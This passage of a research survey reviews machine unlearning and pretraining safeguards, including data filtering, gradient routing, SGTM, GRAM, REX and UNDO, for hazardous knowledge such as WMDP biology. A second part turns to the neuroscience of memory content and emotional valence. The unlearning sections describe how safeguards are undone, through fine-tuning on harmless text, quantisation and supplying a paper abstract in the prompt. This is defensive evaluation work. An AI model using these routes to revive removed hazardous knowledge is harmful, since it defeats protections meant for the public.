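Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss, so that training works mainly on the minor ones. It can be added to other methods. The best results came from combining it with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of MLP layers away from their original directions, and CIR, an earlier technique that filters common directions out of the gradients.

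Defences are hard to compare, because a method that removes less knowledge also leaves less to recover. The pairs below therefore had similar accuracy after unlearning. Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test, so the last column gives accuracy on facts that were not in the relearning data.

| Knowledge | Original model | Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security (WMDP) | 57.6% | MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
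| | | MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| | | MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Biology (WMDP) | 64.0% | MLP Breaking and CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| | | MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% |

With both additions, the models stayed fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing, and their MMLU scores fell by no more than 1.3 points. This is a large improvement on the methods that Deeb and Roger tested. Much of the improvement seems to come from CIR, since adding MCU to CIR in biology made a difference of only 3.3 points.

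The results are still compatible with suppression. According to the formula, a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as long to recover, but it does recover. Xiao and colleagues argue that the remaining changes are in practice out of reach, because the gradients along minor directions differ from text to text and largely cancel out. They leave quantisation to future work and warn developers against treating the method as a complete guarantee.

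Wang and colleagues designed a defence against rounding that imitates it on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting. After four-bit rounding, a model unlearned with gradient difference scored 28.3 on the forgotten news articles with the defence and 50.1 without it. On the retained articles it scored 32.8 with the defence and 47.7 without it, so the defence also prevented most of the accidental recovery of knowledge the model was meant to keep.

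### When suppression is enough

Many uses of unlearning do not require erasure. If a programmer wants a model to stop suggesting an outdated function, it matters little that someone could bring the suggestions back with further training. A publisher that only wants to keep a model from reproducing its novels may be satisfied with suppression that holds up in normal use.

Whether suppressing hazardous knowledge is enough depends on who can change the weights. If a company runs the model on its own computers and users can only send prompts, suppression is enough as long as it withstands determined attempts to get around it. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but they prefer removal, partly because resistance to prompts is difficult to measure. Nobody can try every prompt, and developers have tended to overestimate how well their models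 resist such attempts. Suppression becomes riskier if the company also lets customers fine-tune the model, since even harmless training data can undo it.

Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, and many users will quantise them just to fit the model on their machines. Suppression that disappears under quantisation is therefore useless for published weights. Resistance to relearning still has some value, but how much depends on what the relearning requires. Someone who has to train the model on a collection of dangerous facts already has those facts, so the model adds less to what they can do. The danger is much greater if training on a few harmless texts is enough, because the model then supplies knowledge the person did not have.

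Suppression is hardest to defend when the knowledge is private. A person who asks a company to delete their home address may mainly want strangers not to find it, and reliable suppression would achieve that while it lasted. But the address would remain in the model's weights, which the company could copy, sell, quantise or retrain for another purpose years later, and the company could not truthfully say that it had deleted the address.

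## Preparing for removal during training

Editing and fine-tuning both start from a network that was trained without preparation for later removal. A developer who can foresee what may need to be removed can instead train the network so that a known operation later brings it close to the retrained reference model with little compute. SISA prepares for the removal of single examples by splitting the training data into shards.

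Researchers have tried three ways to keep a whole topic or capability out of the final network. One is to filter it out of the training data, so that nothing needs removing. Another is to make the network store it in reserved weights and then delete those weights. The third is to rebuild the network by training it on the outputs of one that has undergone unlearning.

### Filtering documents

If a filter catches every relevant text, the model trained on the rest is the reference model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering at a realistic size by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological weapons. They used Llama 3.3 70B to compile a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents that accompany the WMDP benchmark. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about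 92%, went straight into the training data. The stricter filter dropped all the others. The milder filter did the same for all but the last 50 billion tokens, when it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which let almost half of them back in. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version. Their general abilities showed no decline.

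They then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of biology papers across 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text is perhaps the more informative test, because it can revive suppressed biology knowledge but can't teach it. This didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that makes the activations for harmful texts perpendicular to their original direction.

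O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about biological threats to the last phase of training, hoping that a misinformed model would be even harder to teach. They found no clear benefit, and the false texts often raised the scores, possibly by teaching the model to recognise a plausible answer. The filtering experiments were also a limited test. Even the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a stronger model.

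*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the usual safeguard for biological models. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins. Several developers of leading language models have also mentioned filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

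### Filtering tokens

A document filter removes a whole article because of one dangerous paragraph, but keeps an article that contains only a single dangerous sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

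Rathi and Radford labelled medical tokens using a network that breaks another model's activations into features. They picked out the features related to medicine and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to mark the rest of the training data. Finally, they either left the marked tokens out of the loss, so that the tokens stayed in the model's input but the model was not trained to predict them, or replaced them with a blank.

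The second method worked better. With it, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, needed about 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered model to reach the same loss on medical text. With whole documents filtered, it needed about 30 times as much. Both factors grew with the size of the model.

The effect is smaller than the 7,000 figure suggests, because the last small improvements in loss take a great deal of computation. But the filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their biology scores fell slightly and their scores in other subjects did not fall. In a free-text answer, one filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

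Relearning medicine to the unfiltered model's level took 13 times as many tokens after blanking as after RMU. After document filtering it took only 1.5 times as many, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering. The two tests differ in subject, filter and comparison method, so the gap has several possible causes. One is that document filters leave in medical remarks that appear in documents about other subjects.

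A common objection to filtering is that a model must have learned about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. On new health questions, the model trained with blanked tokens refused twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing other requests more often. The model probably only has to detect that the words are unfamiliar. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

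Unfamiliarity is a crude signal, though. The filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to discuss one and refuse questions about the other.

### The cost of wrong labels

Filtering depends on accurate labels, because errors either leave hazardous documents in the training data or remove harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant.

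Missed documents are the bigger safety concern. Suppose a training set has 10 trillion tokens and 0.1% of them concern the target. A filter that catches 99% of those still lets through 100 million tokens. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of the target knowledge, a larger model needs a more accurate filter to get the same protection.

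Rathi and Radford measured the damage from labeling errors by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. The classifier already disagreed with 11% of the labels from the feature method, and flipping one label in ten raises this to about 19%. The first few added errors made filtering much less effective, and later ones had a smaller effect. To compensate, they set the classifier to remove anything even slightly suspicious. This worked even with imprecise labels, since a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but it also made the models worse at everything for a given amount of training.

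### Reserving weights for the target

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, handles the label problem differently, by keeping the target text in the training data but controlling which weights it can change. The original version blocks the gradient at certain activations during the backward pass, which also distorts the gradients of other weights. Shilov and colleagues developed a less disruptive version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), which computes all the gradients as usual and then discards the unwanted ones.

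SGTM divides the weights of every transformer block into a small forget part and a large retain part. It also sorts the training data into texts that clearly concern the target, texts that clearly don't, and everything else. A model with two weights illustrates the procedure. Let $r$ be the retain weight and $f$ the forget weight, with starting values $r = 1$ and $f = 0.5$. The model predicts $r + f$, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.2.

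| Step | Correct answer | Prediction | $r$ afterwards | $f$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget batch | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Retain batch | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Unlabelled batch | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Final zeroing | – | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |

In the forget batch, both weights contribute to the prediction and both have a gradient of −1.5. The program discards the gradient of $r$, so only $f$ changes. In the retain batch, the program sets $f$ to zero before making the prediction, so the model has to get the answer right with $r$ alone, as it will after $f$ is removed. The unlabelled batch trains both weights as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets $f$ to zero.

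Target knowledge can leak into the retain part through the unlabelled batch. In the example, the two weights share the update equally because the prediction uses them equally. In a real network, the forget part soon specialises in the target, so even an unlabelled text about the target activates it strongly, and most of the update goes there. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues checked for it by comparing gradients and found that unlabelled target texts mainly changed the forget weights.

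To measure leakage, they trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the zeroing, the model's Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. That is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount, so the leakage was 0.7%. Leakage with a filter is 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns from all the text that the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

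The more realistic test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The model had 254 million weights. In each block, SGTM reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. Wikipedia's topic classifier labeled the articles. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences.

SGTM left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did, while its loss on neighbouring subjects was between those of the two filtered models. The model had apparently learned chemistry from the chemistry articles without absorbing as much of the biology in them. SGTM made training about 6% slower. Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on all the data.

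| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data held about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning the subject after SGTM took roughly two-thirds as much text as learning it originally. That is close to learning it from scratch, and much better evidence of erasure than fine-tuning methods have produced. SGTM's small lead over the weak filter is less meaningful, because its model was slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of the same general quality, the two relearned biology at about the same pace in the later stages. All of these results are measured as loss on text, since the models were too small to answer WMDP's questions.

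### Modules that can be switched off

A hospital and an anonymous user might need different versions of the same model. With filtering, each version requires its own training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built on gradient routing to get them all from one run. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), keeps a large core MLP in every block and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The output is the sum of the parts that are switched on:

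$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_1$ is the core, which is always on, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. On a text about virology, the program switches on the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but it updates the core and the other shared weights only some of the time. On a general text, it updates the core and sometimes switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without a module switched on. After training, four modules give 16 versions of the model.

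Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training updated the shared weights on half of the batches about these subjects, so the core was still exposed to them. Even so, switching off the modules worked about as well as filtering, and fine-tuning restored much less of the knowledge than it did after an ordinary unlearning method. The fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens per subject, a small fraction of what O'Brien and colleagues used.

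They measure ability by the compute ratio, which is the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the tested model's loss. A ratio of 1 means the model has lost no ability, and a ratio of 0 would mean it knows nothing. In a smaller test with children's stories, a topic the model was meant to keep had a ratio of 0.99. A removed topic, stories about deadlines, had a ratio of 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. Both ratios are well above 0 because a story about a deadline is mostly ordinary English, which the model still knows.

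GRAM clearly beat filtering when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels. The average ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which fits the absorption that Shilov and colleagues observed. With complete labels, a simpler method does just as well. It trains the core on filtered data and then fits a small set of added weights (LoRA) for each subject. But these added weights interfered with one another when several sets were active at once, while GRAM's modules did not.

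Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects as the models grew. They suggest that small models mostly learn general language from any text, while large ones also learn the subject, so a large model loses more when the subject is absent. Relearning also became harder with size, but partly because the amount of relearning text stayed the same while the training data grew. The results for the two largest sizes come from one run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's score on the subject it was meant to keep did not fit the trend, which Roland and colleagues attribute to GRAM's settings.

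Researchers have since used gradient routing on larger models, but to target unwanted behaviour learned late in training rather than knowledge from pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports runs on models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning.

### Moving knowledge after pretraining

Most people who want to remove something from a model can't train one from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims to create the separation in models that are already trained. Its method, REX, works with mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token.

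REX adds eight experts to every layer. They start as copies of the experts that the router selects more often for hazardous texts than for general texts, and the method weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous texts update only the new experts and the router, while the model processes general texts without the new experts. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous texts, but not other texts, to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

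The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, before and after further training on 250 million tokens of general instructions.

| Model | Qwen3.5-35B | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| REX, before | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| REX, after | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU, before | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU, after | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

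Putting the experts back into the Qwen model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so a developer could keep a full version for approved users. Without the new experts, the model scored 77.2% on MMLU, compared with 82.4% for the original model.

The table does not prove erasure, for two reasons. First, deleting the new experts lowered Intern-S2's biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the round of RMU then lowered it to 29.6%. Deleting the same number of other experts at random changed almost nothing, so the new experts did hold some of the knowledge, but a good deal of it remained in the rest of the model. Second, REX's further training took place with the new experts attached, so they could absorb anything related to biology, and Jin and colleagues deleted them afterwards. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public version has to fine-tune it without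 those experts, so the figures do not measure how quickly that version would relearn biology.

### Rebuilding a model from its outputs

Lee and colleagues proposed removing hidden knowledge by distilling an unlearned model into a new one with random initial weights. This method also starts from a finished model, but training the new model takes about as much compute as training any other model from scratch.

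Their cheaper variant, UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), damages the old weights instead of discarding them:

1. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, which gives a model with weights $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$.
2. The developer makes a copy, shrinks its weights and adds random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

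3. The damaged copy learns to reproduce the output probabilities of the undamaged one, until it has regained at least 95% of its performance on the retain set.

With $\alpha = 0$, nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the copy starts from random weights. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.05 shrinks to 0.02 and receives noise at 6% of the strength used to initialise a new network. The noise mattered little, and shrinking the weights was often enough.

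A larger $\alpha$ makes unlearning more robust but requires more computation. Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale where 0 is the unlearned model and 1 is a model trained on perfectly filtered data. When small models unlearned Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the computation used for repair, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ slowed relearning noticeably. Multiplication and division required an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55 for a noticeable slowdown. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the filtered model using 60 to 80% as many training steps as that model needed.

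That saving applies to a developer who already has the unwanted model and would otherwise have to retrain. If the developer knows the target from the start, filtering takes one training run, while UNDO would take that run plus most of another. However, UNDO needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data and could use the rest unlabelled, whereas a filter has to judge every document.

The student also cannot be better than its teacher. On arithmetic, RMU produced a teacher that kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right. The student trained on its outputs relearned faster than students with better teachers.

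Results were weaker on a real model. With Gemma 2 2B and the WMDP questions, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly five points, and other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that a longer repair would improve the results at this model size.

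### How the facts were first written

All of these methods change the training procedure or the network. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, asked whether the wording of the training texts alone makes facts easier to unlearn later. They fine-tuned models on invented people, including the fictional writers in TOFU, and gave each model the same facts in different forms. Then they used gradient ascent or a task vector to remove some of the facts.

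To score the result, they increased the strength of unlearning step by step and compared how fast the target facts and the other facts disappeared. A score of 0.5 means both disappeared at the same rate, so the method was not selective.

Facts that the model had learned in three wordings were harder to remove than facts it had learned in one. Removal was easier when the facts to be kept had three wordings. When all facts had three, the second effect outweighed the first, and unlearning was more selective overall. Wu and colleagues think that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more orderly way. Repetition may explain part of these results, since a fact with three wordings also appears in more training texts.

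The arrangement of facts in a passage had a stronger effect. Scores were generally around 0.6 or higher when each training text held a single fact, but close to 0.5 in almost every test when the texts were short biographies and the target was one fact from each. Removal worked better when the target was a complete biography, or one fact from a biography that gave each fact its own sentence. This is a problem for many real requests, because an address or an illness usually appears in the middle of a passage about something else.

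A company fine-tuning a model on customer records could apply these findings at little cost by putting contact details in separate texts and rewording each text a few times. But the experiments cover only fine-tuned models, and the scores measure only the models' outputs, so better scores may reflect more selective suppression of the knowledge rather than its removal.

### Timing, cost, relearning and scale

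| Method | When the target must be known | Main cost | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Before pretraining | Harmless text lost with the rest | 6.9 billion weights |
| Token filtering | Before pretraining | Labels for every token | 1.8 billion |
| SGTM | Before pretraining | About 6% slower training | 254 million |
| GRAM | Before pretraining | Up to 10% more active MLP weights | 5 billion |
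| REX | Before release | Further training, some general ability | 35 billion |
| UNDO | Before distillation | 60–80% of retraining at full strength | 2 billion |

Developers must choose what to make removable before training. This works much better for hazardous knowledge, which they can list in advance, than for private facts. Wu and colleagues give the example of celebrities, some of whom would like a model to forget what Wikipedia says about their families while others would not mind. Developers can't know these preferences before training, and they could not reserve a module for every person on the web. When Roland and colleagues tried up to 20 modules in their story model, removal already became slightly less complete as the number grew.

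Choosing what to remove can be difficult even for hazards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists skills with both good and bad uses, such as attacking and defending computer systems, among the open questions. Another open question is whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless texts that would pass every filter. This is the same problem as deep unlearning, but it arises before training.

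None of the methods stops someone from teaching the model the material again. Relearning takes longer, which matters if the attacker has little text or computing power, but a determined group with a good collection of papers could still do it. An attacker can also supply the material in the prompt, without any training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the abstract of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking to filtering blocked this, but no combination they tried withstood fine-tuning and an abstract together. A model's ability to use information in the prompt could also help a company that keeps its weights private, which could give approved researchers access to a model without the knowledge and a database that supplies it.

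The largest models trained from scratch for these experiments have 6.9 billion weights, and the larger models in the REX experiments were treated only after pretraining. All of them are much smaller than the leading models. Filtering, SGTM and GRAM all worked better as models grew, which is encouraging so far. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that filtering misses, or from a handful of examples it finds with a search tool.

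## How the brain separates the content of a memory from its emotional value

Gradient routing separates kinds of knowledge in a network because developers train it that way. Mammalian brains already seem to separate, to some degree, what a memory contains from how it feels. An adult who was bitten by a dog in childhood may remember the street where it happened and feel no fear, or may tense up near dogs without remembering why. It is less clear how deep the separation goes. The content and the emotion could depend on different brain regions or on different cells within a region, or they could be two responses that sometimes occur without each other.

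### The hippocampus, the amygdala and conditioning

The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in each side of the brain, and people need it to form lasting memories of events and places. Its dentate gyrus makes overlapping sensory information easier to tell apart, according to *Bridging neurobiological mechanisms and translational applications in cognitive science* (2026), and its CA1 region sends signals on to other areas. The amygdala, a small cluster of cells just in front of the hippocampus, is important for learning what is dangerous or rewarding. The two structures work closely together. *Discrete and differentiated encoding of distinct components of spatial experience* (2026) notes that the ventral (lower) part of the hippocampus has connections with the amygdala in both directions.

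An engram is the lasting change in a set of brain cells that stores a memory and allows its recall. Colón, Famuyide and Eisch (2026), in *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, require a causal test before anyone uses the term. Silencing the cells should impair recall, and activating them artificially should cause it. It is not enough for the cells to be active while an animal remembers.

Most of the experiments use conditioning. The researcher presents a neutral cue, such as a picture, a sound or a place, together with something unpleasant, often a mild electric shock. After a few pairings, the cue alone makes a person sweat or startle more strongly, and makes a mouse freeze. The positive or negative value attached to a stimulus or memory is called its valence, and the cue has acquired a negative one. Mice can learn positive valence in the same way if the cue comes with a reward.

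### Patients with damage to one structure or the other

Suppose that damage to the amygdala abolished the sweating response to a cue but left the patient able to say which cue came before the shock. This would not prove that the brain has two systems, because a single system might produce both responses, with sweating being easier to disrupt. Researchers rule this out by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs the sweating response and spares the verbal report, while damage to another region does the reverse. A single system in which one response is easier to disrupt than the other could not produce both patterns.

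Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1995), in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge*, reported a separation between emotional conditioning and factual memory in three patients, each with damage on both sides of the brain. They showed the patients pictures and played them sounds, pairing some with an unpleasant stimulus. They measured the bodily response by skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and asked the patients which pictures and sounds had come with the unpleasant stimulus.

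| Damaged structure | Learned the bodily response | Learned which cues were paired |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | No | Yes |
| Hippocampus | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |

The pattern is very clear, but each row describes only one person. Damage from disease or injury rarely follows anatomical boundaries exactly, and two people can differ in how readily they sweat for reasons unrelated to their injuries. *Impaired fear conditioning following unilateral temporal lobectomy in humans* (LaBar, LeDoux and colleagues, 1995) reports impaired conditioning in a group of patients after surgery on one temporal lobe. Finding this in a group strengthens the evidence linking this part of the brain to conditioned fear. But the temporal lobe contains both the amygdala and the hippocampus, so the study does little to separate their roles.

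Bechara and colleagues also tested learning. Their patients already had the damage when they first saw the cues, so the result shows which structures a person needs to acquire each part of a memory. Whether anyone could remove the emotion from an existing memory is a different and harder question.

Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, studied whether an emotion can persist after the memory of its cause is lost. Their patients had severe amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. According to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*, the researchers showed five patients sad film clips, including a funeral scene, on one day and funny clips on another. They asked about the patients' feelings before the clips, immediately afterwards and again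 20 to 30 minutes later. In a memory test five to ten minutes after the clips, the patients remembered few details, if any, but they still felt sad or happy when last asked about their feelings.

So a feeling can outlast the memory of what caused it, but a mood that lingers for half an hour is not the same as a stored emotional memory. Bechara and colleagues' patient with hippocampal damage responded to particular cues, whereas the sadness after the films was a general state that nobody linked to a cue. Hormones and other slow bodily changes could sustain such a state without any memory. The patients who watched the films may also have been unusually emotional. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of human brain damage, describes a later study in which patients with hippocampal damage had heightened emotional responses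 and, according to both the patients and their relatives, had become more emotional since their illness.

### Switching the valence of an engram

Experiments on mice can go further, because researchers can mark the cells that took part in one experience and switch them on again later. Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, used this technique to ask whether the same cells could come to support the opposite emotion. The procedure took about nine days:

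1. Before training, the researchers injected a virus into either the dentate gyrus or the basolateral amygdala, the part of the amygdala most studied in this work. The virus carried the gene for a protein that makes a neuron fire under blue light. Only strongly active neurons could switch the gene on, and an antibiotic in the food prevented even that.
2. They took the antibiotic away for two days and then gave each male mouse either four foot shocks in a chamber or two hours with a female. The cells active at the time made the light-sensitive protein. The antibiotic then went back into the food, so later events marked no further cells.
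3. Two days later they put the mouse in a long box and switched on the light in its brain whenever it entered one end. Mice with marked shock cells avoided that end, and mice with marked reward cells spent more time there. This happened with both the dentate gyrus and the amygdala.
4. After another two days, they switched on the marked cells while the mouse had the opposite experience. A mouse with marked shock cells, for instance, spent 12 minutes with two females.
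5. Two days after that, they tested the mouse in the box again.

The light now attracted the 16 mice with shock cells marked in the dentate gyrus, but not the 19 with shock cells marked in the amygdala. It also did not attract 20 dentate gyrus mice that had received the light in step 4 without females. Because a mouse can stop avoiding a place without coming to like it, Redondo and colleagues gave further groups the avoidance test both times. Only the dentate gyrus mice that had met females lost much of their avoidance. The reverse switch, from reward to fear, also worked only in the dentate gyrus.

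The change carried over to the chamber where the mice had received the shocks. On their first return there, mice with a switched dentate gyrus engram froze less than before, while those with marked amygdala cells froze more.

Redondo and colleagues then looked for the change in the connection between the dentate gyrus and the amygdala. In another set of mice, they marked cells in both places, activated only the marked dentate gyrus cells, and counted how many of the marked amygdala cells responded. Some overlap always occurs by chance. If 10% of cells are marked and 10% respond, about 1% will do both. After an ordinary experience of the opposite kind, the overlap was well above chance. After the switching procedure, it was smaller but still above chance, although the total number of amygdala cells that responded was about the same. The dentate gyrus cells had apparently gained a link to other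 amygdala cells, and their old link had weakened but not disappeared.

Redondo and colleagues conclude that the dentate gyrus cells represent a place that can take on either value, while individual amygdala cells can drive only fear or only reward. The claim about the amygdala rests on a failed attempt to switch its cells, and a longer or stronger procedure might have succeeded. The claim about the dentate gyrus depends on the mice still recognising the chamber, because a mouse that had forgotten it would also freeze less. The switched mice spent more time sniffing in the chamber than any other group, even after a correction for the time spent frozen. Redondo and colleagues take this as a sign that the chamber had gained a positive value, which would require the mice to recognise it. But sniffing is an indirect measure, and mice also explore new places, so forgetting the chamber could have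 made them sniff more too.

### Which cells respond to good and bad things

If the hippocampus holds the content of a memory and another structure adds the value, hippocampal cells should respond to a stimulus the same way whether the animal likes or fears it. In *Representations of stimulus meaning in the hippocampus*, Biane, Ladow and colleagues (2024) tested this in ventral CA1, where many researchers expected to find a code for valence. They watched individual cells through a microscope in living mice while giving them sugar water, the smell of a female, a mild tail shock or the smell of a coyote.

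Each stimulus activated roughly 20 to 35% of the cells. Among cells that responded to more than one stimulus, 8% responded only to the two pleasant ones, 14% only to the two unpleasant ones, and 78% to a mixture. This looks little like a code for valence. The four stimuli form six pairs, of which one is all pleasant, one is all unpleasant and four are mixed, so cells that responded to two stimuli at random would be 17% pleasant-only, 17% unpleasant-only and 67% mixed. Any cells that responded to three or four stimuli would add to the mixed group.

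Valence might still be present in the pattern of activity across many cells, so Biane and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish sugar from shock and then tested whether it could distinguish the female's smell from the coyote's. If the pleasant stimuli shared a pattern, the classifier should have worked on the smells too, but it did no better than chance. The same method did detect whether a stimulus was a smell, so it could find a shared property when there was one. With four tastes, the activity identified the taste with 80.2% accuracy, while a classifier for pleasant against unpleasant reached 54.3%, slightly better than chance. Biane and colleagues suggest that the mice's mouth movements may account for part of that margin.

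Their most relevant experiment reversed the valence of a single stimulus. Mice initially strongly preferred vanilla milk to water. After the researchers gave them the milk followed by an injection that made them ill, the mice avoided the milk. A classifier trained on the cells' activity before the illness still recognised the milk afterwards with high accuracy. The milk's pattern also became easier to distinguish from that of very salty water, which mice naturally dislike, rather than moving closer to it.

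Mohanta and Tye (2025), in *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence*, accept this result and offer a possible explanation. Telling similar things apart and grouping all good things together are opposing tasks, and the hippocampus appears to specialise in the first. They place the general code for valence in the basolateral amygdala and several reward areas. They also note that many brain circuits make an animal approach or avoid something when stimulated, yet contain no general signal for good or bad. Stimulating cells with light can therefore show that they can drive fear without showing that they represent it.

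Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues (2022), in *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams*, had reached a different conclusion about the same area. They marked cells active during time with a female in one colour and cells active during foot shocks in another. In three mice, the cells for the female lay mostly towards the back of ventral CA1 and the cells for the shocks towards the front, with a mixture in between. In a larger experiment, with four to six mice in each group, later restraint in a tight space mostly reactivated cells from the shocks, and sweetened milk mostly reactivated cells from the time with the female. The two populations also differed in gene activity. Compared with cells from a neutral experience, the activity of 1,104 genes had changed in the positive cells and 474 in the negative ones, with 262 in common.

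These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the hippocampus doesn't respond to valence. But shock and restraint are both stressful and physical as well as unpleasant, and a cell might respond to either of those features instead. Biane and colleagues chose stimuli that made it easier to separate such features from valence. The methods also differ, because the coloured marks pick out cells that were strongly active at some point during a long experience, while the microscope tracks responses from moment to moment. The experiences themselves may also have changed gene activity, in which case the genetic differences don't show that the brain has set aside two types of cell in advance.

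*Stress induces distinct social behavior states encoded by the ventral hippocampus* (2025) gives another reason for caution. After foot shocks, the ventral hippocampal cells active when mice became aggressive hardly overlapped with those active when mice became socially hesitant. The researchers had expected the bad state after the shocks to activate the same set of cells however the mice behaved.

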